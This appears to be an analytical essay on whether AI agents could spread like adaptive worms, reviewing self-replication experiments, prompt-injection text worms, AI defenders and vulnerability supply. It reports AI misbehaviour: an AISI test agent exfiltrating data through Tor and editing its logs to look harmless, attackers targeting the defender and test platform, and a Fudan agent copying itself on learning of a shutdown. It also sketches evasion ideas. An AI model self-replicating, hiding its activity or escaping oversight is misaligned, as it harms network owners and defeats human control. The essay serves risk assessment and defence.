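Once a flaw is public, defenders need to patch it before attackers exploit it, and attackers were getting faster well before AI agents could help them. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Using a slightly different measure, VulnCheck found that about 32% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they became public.

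AI can explain very little of this decline. Most of it had happened by the spring of 2024, when, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. It more likely happened because criminals became better organised and because researchers often publish working exploits soon after a patch.

There is also little delay left for AI to remove. If attackers already use a third of these flaws by the day of publication, writing exploits faster can't bring those attacks forward by much, because the attackers already knew about the flaws. AI would do more to increase the number of flaws that attackers exploit. Attackers never use most published flaws, partly because each exploit takes a skilled person's time.

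Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November 2026 software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later, because those attacks used old weaknesses. Counts of exploitation may also understate AI's role, since victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

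### Is this adaptation or replay?

Some cases seem to fit the sceptical view that the models have read nearly everything published about breaking into computers and are only replaying it. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found an attack that worked on an AI company, then repeated it against about thirty others in four days, with small changes for each. A fixed-exploit worm with a few adjustable settings might have done something similar.

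Zero Energy is hard to explain this way. AISI had planted no route, so the models had no intended answer to recognise and had to find out which weaknesses the network had and how to combine them. The individual techniques may still have been familiar. AISI judges some of them to be new, but that is harder to check than whether the models reached the goal.

Human intruders also mostly recombine known techniques, so whether an agent invents new techniques or only combines known ones in new ways matters less than it seems. In either case, studying one of the agent's attacks may not help predict the next.

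There is therefore strong evidence that agents change tactics at run time. It comes from more than one laboratory, from models by different companies, and from real intrusions in which the human operators left the details to the AI. There is less evidence that agents invent techniques during a break-in, and it comes mainly from Zero Energy. In real attacks, agents have seldom needed new techniques because old weaknesses still work.

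However, an agent needs time to work out a route. At a median of 15.4 hours per network, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could take over about 1.6 networks like Zero Energy a day. At Code Red's peak growth rate, each infected machine broke into about 43 others a day. The comparison is rough, because a network contains many machines and most networks are easier to enter than Zero Energy. Still, an agent that has to study each target would spread far more slowly than the fastest worms, unless it found an exploit it could reuse without further study.

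## Has an AI agent been shown to spread like a worm?

Yes, AI agents have spread like worms on test networks. The agents in the previous section attacked from computers they already had, but a worm must also start copies of itself that attack further machines. By late 2026, several teams had shown AI agents doing some or all of this. In every case, the researchers made at least one step easier than it would be outside the laboratory, though which step varied.

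### The Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues ran the fullest test. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's network, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as a printer and a camera. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm had no advance information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It used one open-weight model from 2025, without further training, that was small enough to run on a single high-end GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models).

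The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were published software flaws, including 11 from the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. Others were general mistakes, such as factory passwords, missing login checks and web forms that accept whatever a visitor types without validating it. The worm could enter several machines only with a password it had found on another.

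| Stage | Machines per run, on average | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 61.8% |

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it is the percentage exploited of the machines whose weakness the worm had found, not of all 33.

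The copies made further copies, for an average of about five generations. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh.

The second and third rows of the table are the most reliable. An agent that controls a machine can alter its own logs, so the researchers inspected every machine directly after each run and reported only what the logs and the inspection agreed on. The first row is less reliable because another AI model judged whether the worm's description of a weakness matched the planted one.

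Once the worm had found a weakness, it took control about equally often with published flaws (52% of the time, averaged over machines) and general mistakes (55%). This is probably the best evidence in the paper that an agent adds something a longer list of exploits would not. Published flaws often have public exploit code that the agent only has to adjust, but a mistake in one company's own web form has no such code, so the agent has to work out an attack from what it sees.

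Guan and colleagues did not run a scripted worm on the same network, though. A program with a long list of public exploits and common passwords might have compromised many of the same machines, and faster. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 61.8% depended on reasoning.

### How weak attempts add up

Individual attacks often failed. The worm found the weakness in 82% of attempts, gained access 44% of the time, and started a copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into. The 44% seems to count only attempts in which the worm had already found the weakness, because the results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%.

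In about two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the agent found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique, but wrote faulty attack code or used its tools wrongly. In another quarter, it knew what kind of weakness to look for but couldn't find it on the machine. Better models should make fewer of both kinds of error.

The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again. If each attempt had a 34% chance of success, the worm would compromise a machine within three attempts 71% of the time and within five 87% of the time. Its copies reserved targets so that two did not attack the same machine at once, and they shared every password they found. When one copy gave up on a machine, another could start over, perhaps with a different plan.

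The average combines very different success rates for individual machines, as these five examples from the paper's results show. Success means full control, which on some machines required exploiting a second weakness as well as the one listed.

| Weakness | Attempts over the 15 runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that ran visitors' text as commands | 15 | 15 |
| A 2026 flaw in Marimo, a programming tool | 27 | 13 |
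| A password reused from another machine | 38 | 11 |
| The Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited | 30 | 8 |
| The web software flaw behind the 2017 Equifax data breach | 54 | 1 |

The worm never failed to exploit the first of these, which is much like the mistake in the dental surgery's booking page. It failed in 53 of 54 attempts on the last, one of the best-known flaws of the past decade. Retrying helps when an attempt fails by bad luck, but it does little when the model can't do the task at all.

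The fourth row shows that an agent gives up some reliability in exchange for flexibility. WannaCry carried a working exploit for that flaw, while the agent had to work out how to exploit it and failed 22 times in 30. But a worm with only WannaCry's exploit could have used it on just one of the 33 machines.

In the earlier outbreak model, a worm can spread even with a low success rate. The spread rate, β, is the number of attempts a copy makes per day multiplied by the chance that an attempt produces a new copy. That chance was about 30% here (34% times 88%), so while most machines are still vulnerable, the worm grows if each copy makes more than three or four attempts before it is removed. Nobody was removing copies in the main runs, so the worm would have kept growing even with a much lower success rate, though more slowly.

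The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first, rather than exponentially as with Code Red, and then rose more slowly once the remaining machines were harder to infect. The network may have been too small to show exponential growth. Limited computing power may also have slowed the worm, since each run could send the model only about ten requests at a time, regardless of the number of copies. The experiment shows copies making copies over several generations, but not the exponential growth that made earlier worms so hard to stop.

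In one further run, the worm spread much faster because the researchers had mistakenly packed a file of the network's administrator passwords in with it. The agent found the passwords, and its copies shared them. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had missed, which still had the passwords and soon spread through the network again. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their results, but it suggests that one well-placed password could greatly speed up a worm's spread on a real network. It also shows that removing almost every copy does little good while the passwords still work.

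### Recent flaws but no zero-days

The worm exploited published flaws, bad settings and weak passwords, all of which the owners could have fixed. Guan and colleagues say in their FAQ that it found no zero-days, and point out that most real attacks don't use them either.

Three of the published flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm still gained full control of the three machines with these flaws in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), a better rate than its average for the whole network. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm can use a new flaw without any change to the model.

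The evidence that the worm can turn the announcement of a new flaw into a way into a machine comes from a single program, Marimo. Its flaw was the only one of the three that let the worm in from outside, and it worked in 13 of 27 attempts. The other 28 of the 41 successes used two Linux flaws that only give more control to somebody who is already on the machine, so the worm first had to get in with a reused password.

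The agent also got a lot of help from the announcements. For the two Linux flaws, it read a document of public instructions for exploiting them. The test network had no internet connection, so the researchers must have put the document in the worm's reference material themselves. A worm outside the test network would have to fetch such documents or receive them from its author, as Conficker received updates. But the author would only have to send a description that somebody else had published, rather than a finished exploit.

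In the outbreak model, this adds slightly to the re-exposure rate, ω. An exploit for one of the two Linux flaws was public before most versions of Linux had a patch, so installing the patch quickly was not an option at first. The worm exploited this flaw successfully in 15 of 17 attempts.

A worm based on a newly found flaw appeared in September 2026, but people built it. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2026), the security firm Calif describes WeWorm, a demonstration worm that spreads between phones through calls on the messaging app WeChat, even if the victim doesn't answer. Working with AI, Calif's team found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. They say such a project used to take a larger team months.

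WeWorm uses a powerful new exploit for WeChat, a very widely used app. Its makers chose that exploit in advance, so a single patch would stop it, but no single patch would stop the Toronto worm, which has many ordinary ways to break in. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a worm that finds flaws like the one in WeChat as it spreads. In the near future, AI-assisted worms with fixed exploits may pose at least as much risk as adaptive ones, because nine days or so is little work for a skilled team to produce a worm of WeWorm's quality.

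### What the researchers supplied

The Toronto network suited the worm because every machine had a weakness it could in principle exploit, every machine could reach every other, and there was no security software or staff to stop it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to test whether the agent could use reasoning to break into varied machines, not whether it could find a few weak ones among many strong ones.

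The design also guaranteed one of the paper's conclusions, because the researchers gave nearly every machine a different weakness, so patching any one flaw could protect at most a machine or two. On a real network, many computers run the same software with the same settings, and a single patch or change of password policy can protect hundreds. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much patching would slow such a worm.

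For at least two machines, the researchers supplied a login with limited rights, so the worm only had to turn that access into full control on those machines. This makes little difference to the total.

The harness matters more, because it gave the model details of known flaws and written advice on attack techniques, chosen to fit the situation. It also translated confusing error messages into plain statements that the model could act on. The researchers argue that small models reason well enough to attack a network but know too little, and that the harness supplies the missing knowledge. They say a simpler design, with one instruction and free use of the tools, failed quickly, but they give no figures for it. They have also withheld much of the harness so that nobody can copy it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the attack logic the model generated and how much it took from advice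 that people had prepared.

Copying relied even more on prepared tools. At first the agent kept making errors when installing its software on unfamiliar machines. The researchers then gave it tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and launched the copy, and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. The 88% therefore partly reflects those tools. I would not count this against the worm, because any worm's author writes its copying routine in advance, and the claim that this one is adaptive rests on how it breaks in.

 

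Computing power is a larger gap, because the worm never had to install its own model in the main runs. The copies in all 15 runs sent their queries to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. The researchers tested installation separately, on the five machines that were meant to have GPUs. They gave the agent administrator logins, and it had to copy itself across, start the model and launch a copy that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying the worm without the model worked in 30 of 32.

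In an average main run, the worm took control of about four of those five machines. At the rate in the separate test, two or three of the captured machines would have had a working model. That might well be enough to keep a worm going, because copies on weaker machines can send their queries to a copy that has a GPU, but the estimate combines results from two experiments. No single run had the worm break in, install its model on the captured machine and then rely on that model for its next attack, so the paper's description of the worm as self-sustaining goes a little beyond what the worm did.

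Some of the edits that the agents made to their own code, mentioned earlier, came after failed attempts.

### Other tests of self-replication

Before the Toronto experiment, researchers had already studied whether AI agents could copy themselves, separately from whether they could break into other machines. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two AI systems built on openly available models could replicate without human help. The agent had to start a running copy of itself elsewhere on a system it could already use, so it did not have to find or break into another machine. The task took roughly 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which language models do well.

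In follow-up work published in March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan also tested whether an agent would copy itself without a direct request, after reading a notice that the old system was about to be shut down. This test is relevant to how an outbreak might start by accident, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could get into other people's machines. Guan and colleagues point out that studies of this kind show replication is an emerging ability but don't test spread by breaking into a varied network.

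In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the separate skills an AI model needs to replicate itself. Seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. No model had every skill, and the institute warned that even a model that passed every test might fail to combine the skills.

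In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave several models a harness, told them to replicate, and directed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that runs on one high-end GPU, spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Palisade stopped the experiment after three stages, while the last copy was still running.

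This experiment fills the main gap in the Toronto runs, because the model moved from machine to machine along with the program. But it used only a short chain of prepared targets, so it shows much less than the Toronto runs about whether an agent can handle whatever machines it encounters. Together, the two experiments make it hard to argue that any one step is impossible. A single experiment in which the model moved with the program across varied targets would be better evidence.

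In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts objected that large models are too big to spread like this, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. One of them thought a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at all. The objection seems right for the largest models, but it applies less to the model Palisade used, whose 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressed versions can be a quarter of that size.

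### A worm on television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which examined whether a worm could run on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on them.

In the first of several parts of the work, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that this worked, but slowly. The speed was 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed,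 a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes, and the Toronto worm needed hundreds of answers for each target. This part shows that the boxes together can run a model of that size, but nothing spread from box to box.

A second test did involve spreading. The researchers used eight cloud computers, set up to behave like Android devices, instead of the boxes, and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself across and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

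The small models that suit cheap devices could not carry out the whole process, and the model that could is larger. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Saxton's own experiment illustrates how far the very smallest models still have to go. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

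The test also didn't require the AI programs to break into the machines, because the researchers had left a maintenance connection on each one that anyone could use without a password. They describe the results as an upper bound for that reason. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the open connection and wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He added that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs and that the programs had instructions to spread.

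Because the test gave open access, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on it would still not have shown that it could break into anything, although some cheap devices are so poorly secured that breaking into them might not take much skill. The instruction to spread is less of a problem, because anyone who released a worm on purpose would give it the same instruction. It matters only if the concern is that an agent might start to spread unprompted.

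Two smaller results relate more directly to adaptation. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, so an agent may be able to set itself up on devices that its author never planned for. And when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models themselves did not change, but later copies started with better information. This is the closest these experiments came to a worm that improves as it spreads, though the copies got better at installing themselves, not at breaking in.

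The table sets out what each team showed.

| Team | Breaking in | Running a model on the new machine | Copies making copies | Main help or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024–25 | Not tested | Yes, on a system the agent could already use | Tried on a small scale | Access to the system |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Yes, on deliberately vulnerable machines | Yes | Three stages | Prepared targets |
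| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes, with many kinds of weakness | Only in a separate test, with logins supplied | Up to seven generations | Shared GPUs and prepared copying tools |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Not tested | Yes, with GLM-5.2 as the agent | All eight machines in four of five trials | No password on the targets |

### Worms made of text

Some "AI worms" are instead pieces of text that pass from one AI assistant to another. They don't need to break into a computer in the usual sense.

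Suppose the receptionist at the dental surgery uses an AI assistant to answer email. A message arrives with a hidden passage instructing any assistant that reads it to copy the passage into its replies. If the assistant obeys, the passage reaches other people's inboxes, and their assistants may obey it too. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm of this kind, which Guan and colleagues call RAGworm and distinguish from their own Toronto worm. RAGworm attacks an AI model and uses it to spread, whereas the model in the Toronto worm carries out the attack.

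A text worm resembles a fixed-exploit worm in that its author writes the passage in advance and relies on one weakness, the tendency of assistants to sometimes treat the text they are reading as instructions. The company that runs an assistant can change it for all users at once, which is quicker than waiting for millions of people to install a patch. But no one has a complete fix for this weakness, so a new passage may work after the company has blocked the old one.

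Text worms change as they spread, but so far this has mostly weakened them. In one set of experiments with more capable agents, which can run programs as well as write messages, about 65% of attacks succeeded, and the worm survived up to five hops. It weakened mainly because the agents garbled the text when they passed it on. Random changes tend to break a worm's instructions, just as they tend to break a metamorphic virus's code.

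A third possibility falls between the two. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a general framework and a few small text files that define a particular agent. Such an agent could replicate by copying its files to another machine and connecting to the same model from there. The model stays where it is, usually with the company that sells access to it. The files total around 50 kilobytes, about a millionth of the 54 gigabytes in the earlier example, so the size of the model would no longer limit the agent's spread.

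But the agent would then depend on an account with the company that runs the model, and the company could close that account. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using commercial models through stolen keys, to show that it could do without them. They expect that a future worm could use both commercial models and its own. It would then have a stronger model while the stolen keys worked and its own weaker one afterwards. The keys might work for a while, since the French-speaking activist who attacked WordPress sites ran a month-long campaign on stolen ones.

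## What still stops an agent that patching one flaw does not?

Several old defences still work against an adaptive agent because they do not depend on which flaw it uses. The agent always has to reach the next machine, get into it and start a copy there, and defenders can interfere with each step. Defenders also have more time than they had against Slammer or Code Red, because an agent that works out every attack for itself is slow.

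### What adaptation costs

Slammer reached over 90% of its victims within ten minutes, while the Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of 33 machines. Guan and colleagues explain that the model took hundreds of queries per target to explore the machine, plan an attack and write the code, steps that a worm with a finished exploit skips.

Under the persistence condition, the worm dies out if β/γ, the number of machines that one copy could infect before somebody removed it, is below 1. So defenders can stop the worm, however many new flaws it finds, if they clean up or disconnect an infected machine, on average, before it infects another. The table shows roughly how long they would have.

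| Worm or agent | Average time before one copy infects another machine, early on |
|---|---|
| Slammer | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 33 minutes |
| Palisade's agent | 50 minutes |
| Toronto worm | 7 hours to 1.4 days |

The range for the Toronto worm comes from two readings of the same result. If infections followed an S-shaped curve that reached half the network in five days, each copy would infect about 0.7 machines a day. But the count rose in roughly a straight line, by about three machines a day, and if the first copy kept up that pace by itself, defenders would have only about seven hours.

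The Palisade figure comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, and it counts only successful jumps to deliberately vulnerable machines. Spread through an ordinary network would probably be slower. Still, the agent reached that speed even though it had to move its whole model each time, so an adaptive attack need not take days.

Patching also gives defenders more time. If only a fifth of machines are vulnerable, a copy takes about five times as long to infect another. Against the Toronto worm, that gives defenders a day and a half to a week.

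Faster hardware and better models would take this time away. In the earlier worked example, the worm needed a new way into the average protected machine about every 80 days. It would need one every 30 days if it spread half as fast, but only every 2.7 years if it spread ten times as fast.

Some of the speed-up could come without new hardware. Only about 30% of the Toronto worm's attempts produced a new copy, so a worm whose model nearly always succeeded would spread about three times as fast. The Decoder reports that the success rate of leading models in Palisade's replication tests rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Open-weight models, which a self-sufficient worm would need, lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months in tests that AISI ran in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps of spring 2026.

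Copies could also save time by sharing a finished attack, but one patch would then slow them down again.

### Tests with a defender in the network

Most tests of AI attackers have no opponent. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 on four test networks, first alone and then against an AI defender that could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords and disconnect machines. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the lead authors' company. The attacker did not copy itself, so the study tested intrusion, not a worm.

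On the first two networks, the attacker tried to capture marker files within an hour. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines it took over.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 files | None | None |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 files | None | None |
| A company | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours | 11 machines in 5 hours |
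| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 7 hours | None in 5 hours |

The first two rows show what happened when the defence covered every machine. A single defender with control of the whole network was enough, and cost $1 to $7 an hour. When the defender guarded one machine out of 30, the attacker captured 18 to 21 files, about as many as with no defender, because it could get in through identical machines nearby. The paper's headline figure, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, leaves these cases out.

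The defenders also had advantages that real defenders may lack. They started with the administrator passwords and a full map of the network, and on the last two networks they had 30 minutes to prepare. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rightly argue that organisations know their own networks better than an intruder does, but few organisations have a complete map.

The zeros in the table can be misleading because the score measured only what the attacker captured, so a defender could score perfectly by disconnecting its servers. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes another AI defender, uses a fairer measure that also includes the disruption the defender causes.

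The last row compares sessions of very different lengths. Without a defender, the attacker took only three machines in its first four hours on that network, so the defenders may not have saved all 16. Still, the attacker had stopped making progress by the time the researchers ended each run.

### Defences that do not depend on the flaw

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists segmenting networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching as measures that would still break the Toronto worm's routes. This list is a judgement about the worm's design, since nobody has tested the worm against these measures. The tests with active defenders provide some evidence on the first three.

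Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. This blocks discovery, and a copy can't attack a machine it can't reach. The Toronto network had no divisions, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. On the 30-machine network, the attacker missed ten databases even when nobody was defending them, because it never found the only connection to them.

That attacker had only an hour. Given two days on the network of two organisations, it took over machines in 12 segments, though a shared administrator password that opened six of them helped greatly. Every divided network needs some openings so that people can work, and an agent with enough time can look for them. It may also find unintended openings, like the wrong router setting on AISI's Zero Energy network.

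Checking every access request, the idea behind zero trust, makes it harder to get into a machine from a trusted neighbour or with a stolen password. With no defender, the attacker on the company network in the third row took 11 machines without exploiting any software flaw. It used factory passwords, reused passwords and administrators' ordinary tools, so patching every program would not have helped. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, would have made those passwords much less useful, although the researchers did not test this.

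An agent can weaken these checks by taking over a computer where somebody is already logged in and acting as that person. The damage then depends on how much that person's account can reach. For example, if a receptionist's account opens only the appointment book, an agent using that account can open only the appointment book.

Revoking credentials takes away access the agent has already gained. On the company network, the Opus defender replaced all the passwords for the central login system, and the attacker needed three times as long to take over about half as many machines. The alias2-mini defender replaced none and did not slow the attacker. Each defender was run only once, and they differed in other ways, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also attribute most of the Opus defender's success to the new passwords.

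The Opus defender still lost because it had left factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs recorded the commands it used to set new passwords. The attacker read one of the new passwords in those logs and used it to take over the central login system. So defenders have to secure their own tools first, or an agent can watch them respond. In early versions of the experiment, blocked attackers went after the defender's machine and the test platform until the researchers told them not to.

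Isolating an infected machine stops it from attacking others or starting copies. On the network of two organisations, the Opus defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and by minute 48 had blocked the attacker's address everywhere it mattered. The attacker tried for another six hours to get around the block but failed.

That attacker used one machine, while a worm attacks from many. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports Palisade's researchers' point that shutting down one computer is not enough if there are working copies elsewhere. If there are 20 copies and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, they have about a 36% chance of finding them all. One missed copy of an agent might then get back into machines that people have since patched.

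### Can an agent stay unnoticed?

Defenders can isolate a machine only after they notice something wrong, and their time to respond starts running at infection. They can detect unusual behaviour without knowing which flaw the agent exploited. For example, they might notice a printer scanning other devices on its network, or a reception computer trying to log in to a server it has never used.

The Hugging Face break-in is a real test of this, although the intruder was a set of agents, not a worm. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts connected the signs of the intrusion and flagged it. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving between several groups of the company's servers. The Toronto worm could have kept growing for that long. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches somebody within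 minutes on any day.

AISI reacted faster in July 2026, when one of its own test agents misbehaved. Staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They isolated the affected systems within about an hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. However, they already knew they were running attack agents and on which machines. The agent had also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, although its task was only to solve security challenges.

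Hiding may be harder for current models than breaking in. McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, calls the Hugging Face attack "loud". He argues that models have no public collection of stealth techniques to learn from and that training on coding tasks doesn't reward them for going unnoticed. He works for Sophos, which sells detection products, but an outside test supports him. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

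Attackers can make up for some of this by trial and error. McKerchar also describes an attacker who had a dozen AI agents test ways around security software and covered more than 70 techniques in days instead of weeks. Practising on an unfamiliar network is harder, because a failed test may set off an alarm.

Decoys take advantage of this. A decoy is a machine that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to log in to it is suspicious. Defenders can also fill it with text that misleads an AI attacker, which exploits the same weakness that text worms do. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that one version fooled attacking agents 95% of the time, but it describes the whole approach as preliminary. Better models may be harder to fool.

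Another possible sign is heavy computing load on a machine that runs a model for hundreds of queries per target, perhaps at night when nobody is using it. The Toronto worm made no attempt to hide the load. An agent with full control of a machine could try to hide it, or could choose machines that already run AI models all day. Nobody seems to have measured how well this kind of detection works.

Machines that can run a model are also scarcer than machines that can run a small program, although copies on weaker machines can use a model on another machine. Disabling every infected machine that runs a model would leave the other copies unable to plan an attack, unless they could reach a model outside the network. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. Segmenting the network could also cut off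 copies on weaker machines from the models they rely on.

### Did the coverage overstate the danger?

Several security experts thought ordinary defenses could still stop such an agent, mostly because the test networks were so easy to attack. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept". He said even basic monitoring could flag some of its scanning and repeated break-in attempts. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a similar objection to Palisade's experiment in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly".

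Speaking to Live Science, Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since malicious code has always been able to threaten any connected device with vulnerable software. He recommended the usual measures, including prompt patching, strong passwords and two-factor authentication.

Two security chiefs quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* also recommend familiar controls, but they differ on how the messiness of real networks would affect a worm. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet thinks that old systems, security tools and inconsistent settings would make it harder for a worm to spread than in a laboratory. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security worries that old systems and forgotten exceptions are where a worm would get in. Both could be right, because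 a mixture of systems makes any one attack less useful but gives an agent more mistakes to find.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm left obvious traces, such as regular contact between copies and systematic reuse of passwords, because they chose not to build in any concealment. A future attacker could have the agent delete logs or imitate normal traffic to evade monitoring.

This reply is fair for those particular traces but weaker for scanning and failed attacks. An agent makes these because it doesn't know its target, so they are partly a consequence of adapting. It could space them out to attract less attention, but then it would spread more slowly and give defenders more time. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, modern security tools could detect the failed attempts, though this should become harder as models and hardware improve.

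Others thought the alarm was justified. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that the worm would find another hole if somebody patched the first. In Scientific American, David Lie called the work a "wake-up call" and urged researchers to develop countermeasures soon.

The critics have the stronger argument about the June 2026 worm, which ran on a small model and had never faced a defender. They have less evidence about what might follow it. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over the much better protected Zero Energy network, and there seems to be no public test of a model that strong against defenders who respond during the attack.

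## Will defenders with the same tools run the supply of flaws down?

Defenders can probably run down the supply of flaws in software that its makers search thoroughly and its users update quickly, though Firefox, the best-documented case, shows no clear sign of running out of flaws yet. Machines that get updates late or never may be worse off, because each published fix points attackers to a flaw those machines still have. Both effects matter for an adaptive agent because it needs a supply of new ways in to keep an outbreak going.

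### The defender's argument

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues most confidently that defenders will run the supply down. A browser is too large to defend completely, and an attacker needs only one gap, so browser makers never expected to eliminate attacks and tried to make them very expensive instead. Attackers who could pay for months of skilled work could still find a flaw. If AI makes such flaws cheap to find, makers can find and fix them first. "The defects are finite," Mozilla writes, and it expects defenders to find them all.

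The maker also has an advantage of scale. The company behind the dental surgery's booking software can search its code for flaws once and send the fixes to every surgery that uses it.

As evidence that the flaws are finite, Mozilla says that Claude Mythos Preview found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla infers that stronger models won't uncover whole new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in parts that people can understand. It acknowledges in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to follow, and flaws might then multiply as fast as anyone can find them.

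### Are flaws few or many?

In The Atlantic in May 2014, Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. The Dailydave mailing-list post *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties* takes up the same question. Suppose an attacker knows one flaw in the booking program, and its maker finds and fixes nine flaws at random. If the program has ten flaws, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's flaw is among the nine. If it has 10,000, the chance is about 0.1%, so the fixes do almost nothing to stop the attacker.

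Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that a heavily studied program such as Chrome has few enough flaws that fixing them helps, but that the world has an enormous amount of other code, which changes fast. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. This conflicts with Mozilla's claim less than it seems to, because a program can have a finite number of flaws at any moment and still never run out if programmers keep adding new ones.

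Defenders can run the supply of flaws down, but how far depends as much on new code as on the search for existing flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its maker fixes a tenth of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 10 a month. About 350 flaws are left after a year, and the number eventually levels off at 100, where fixes and new flaws balance. If the maker starts using AI to write code and this triples the number of new flaws, the number levels off at 300 instead.

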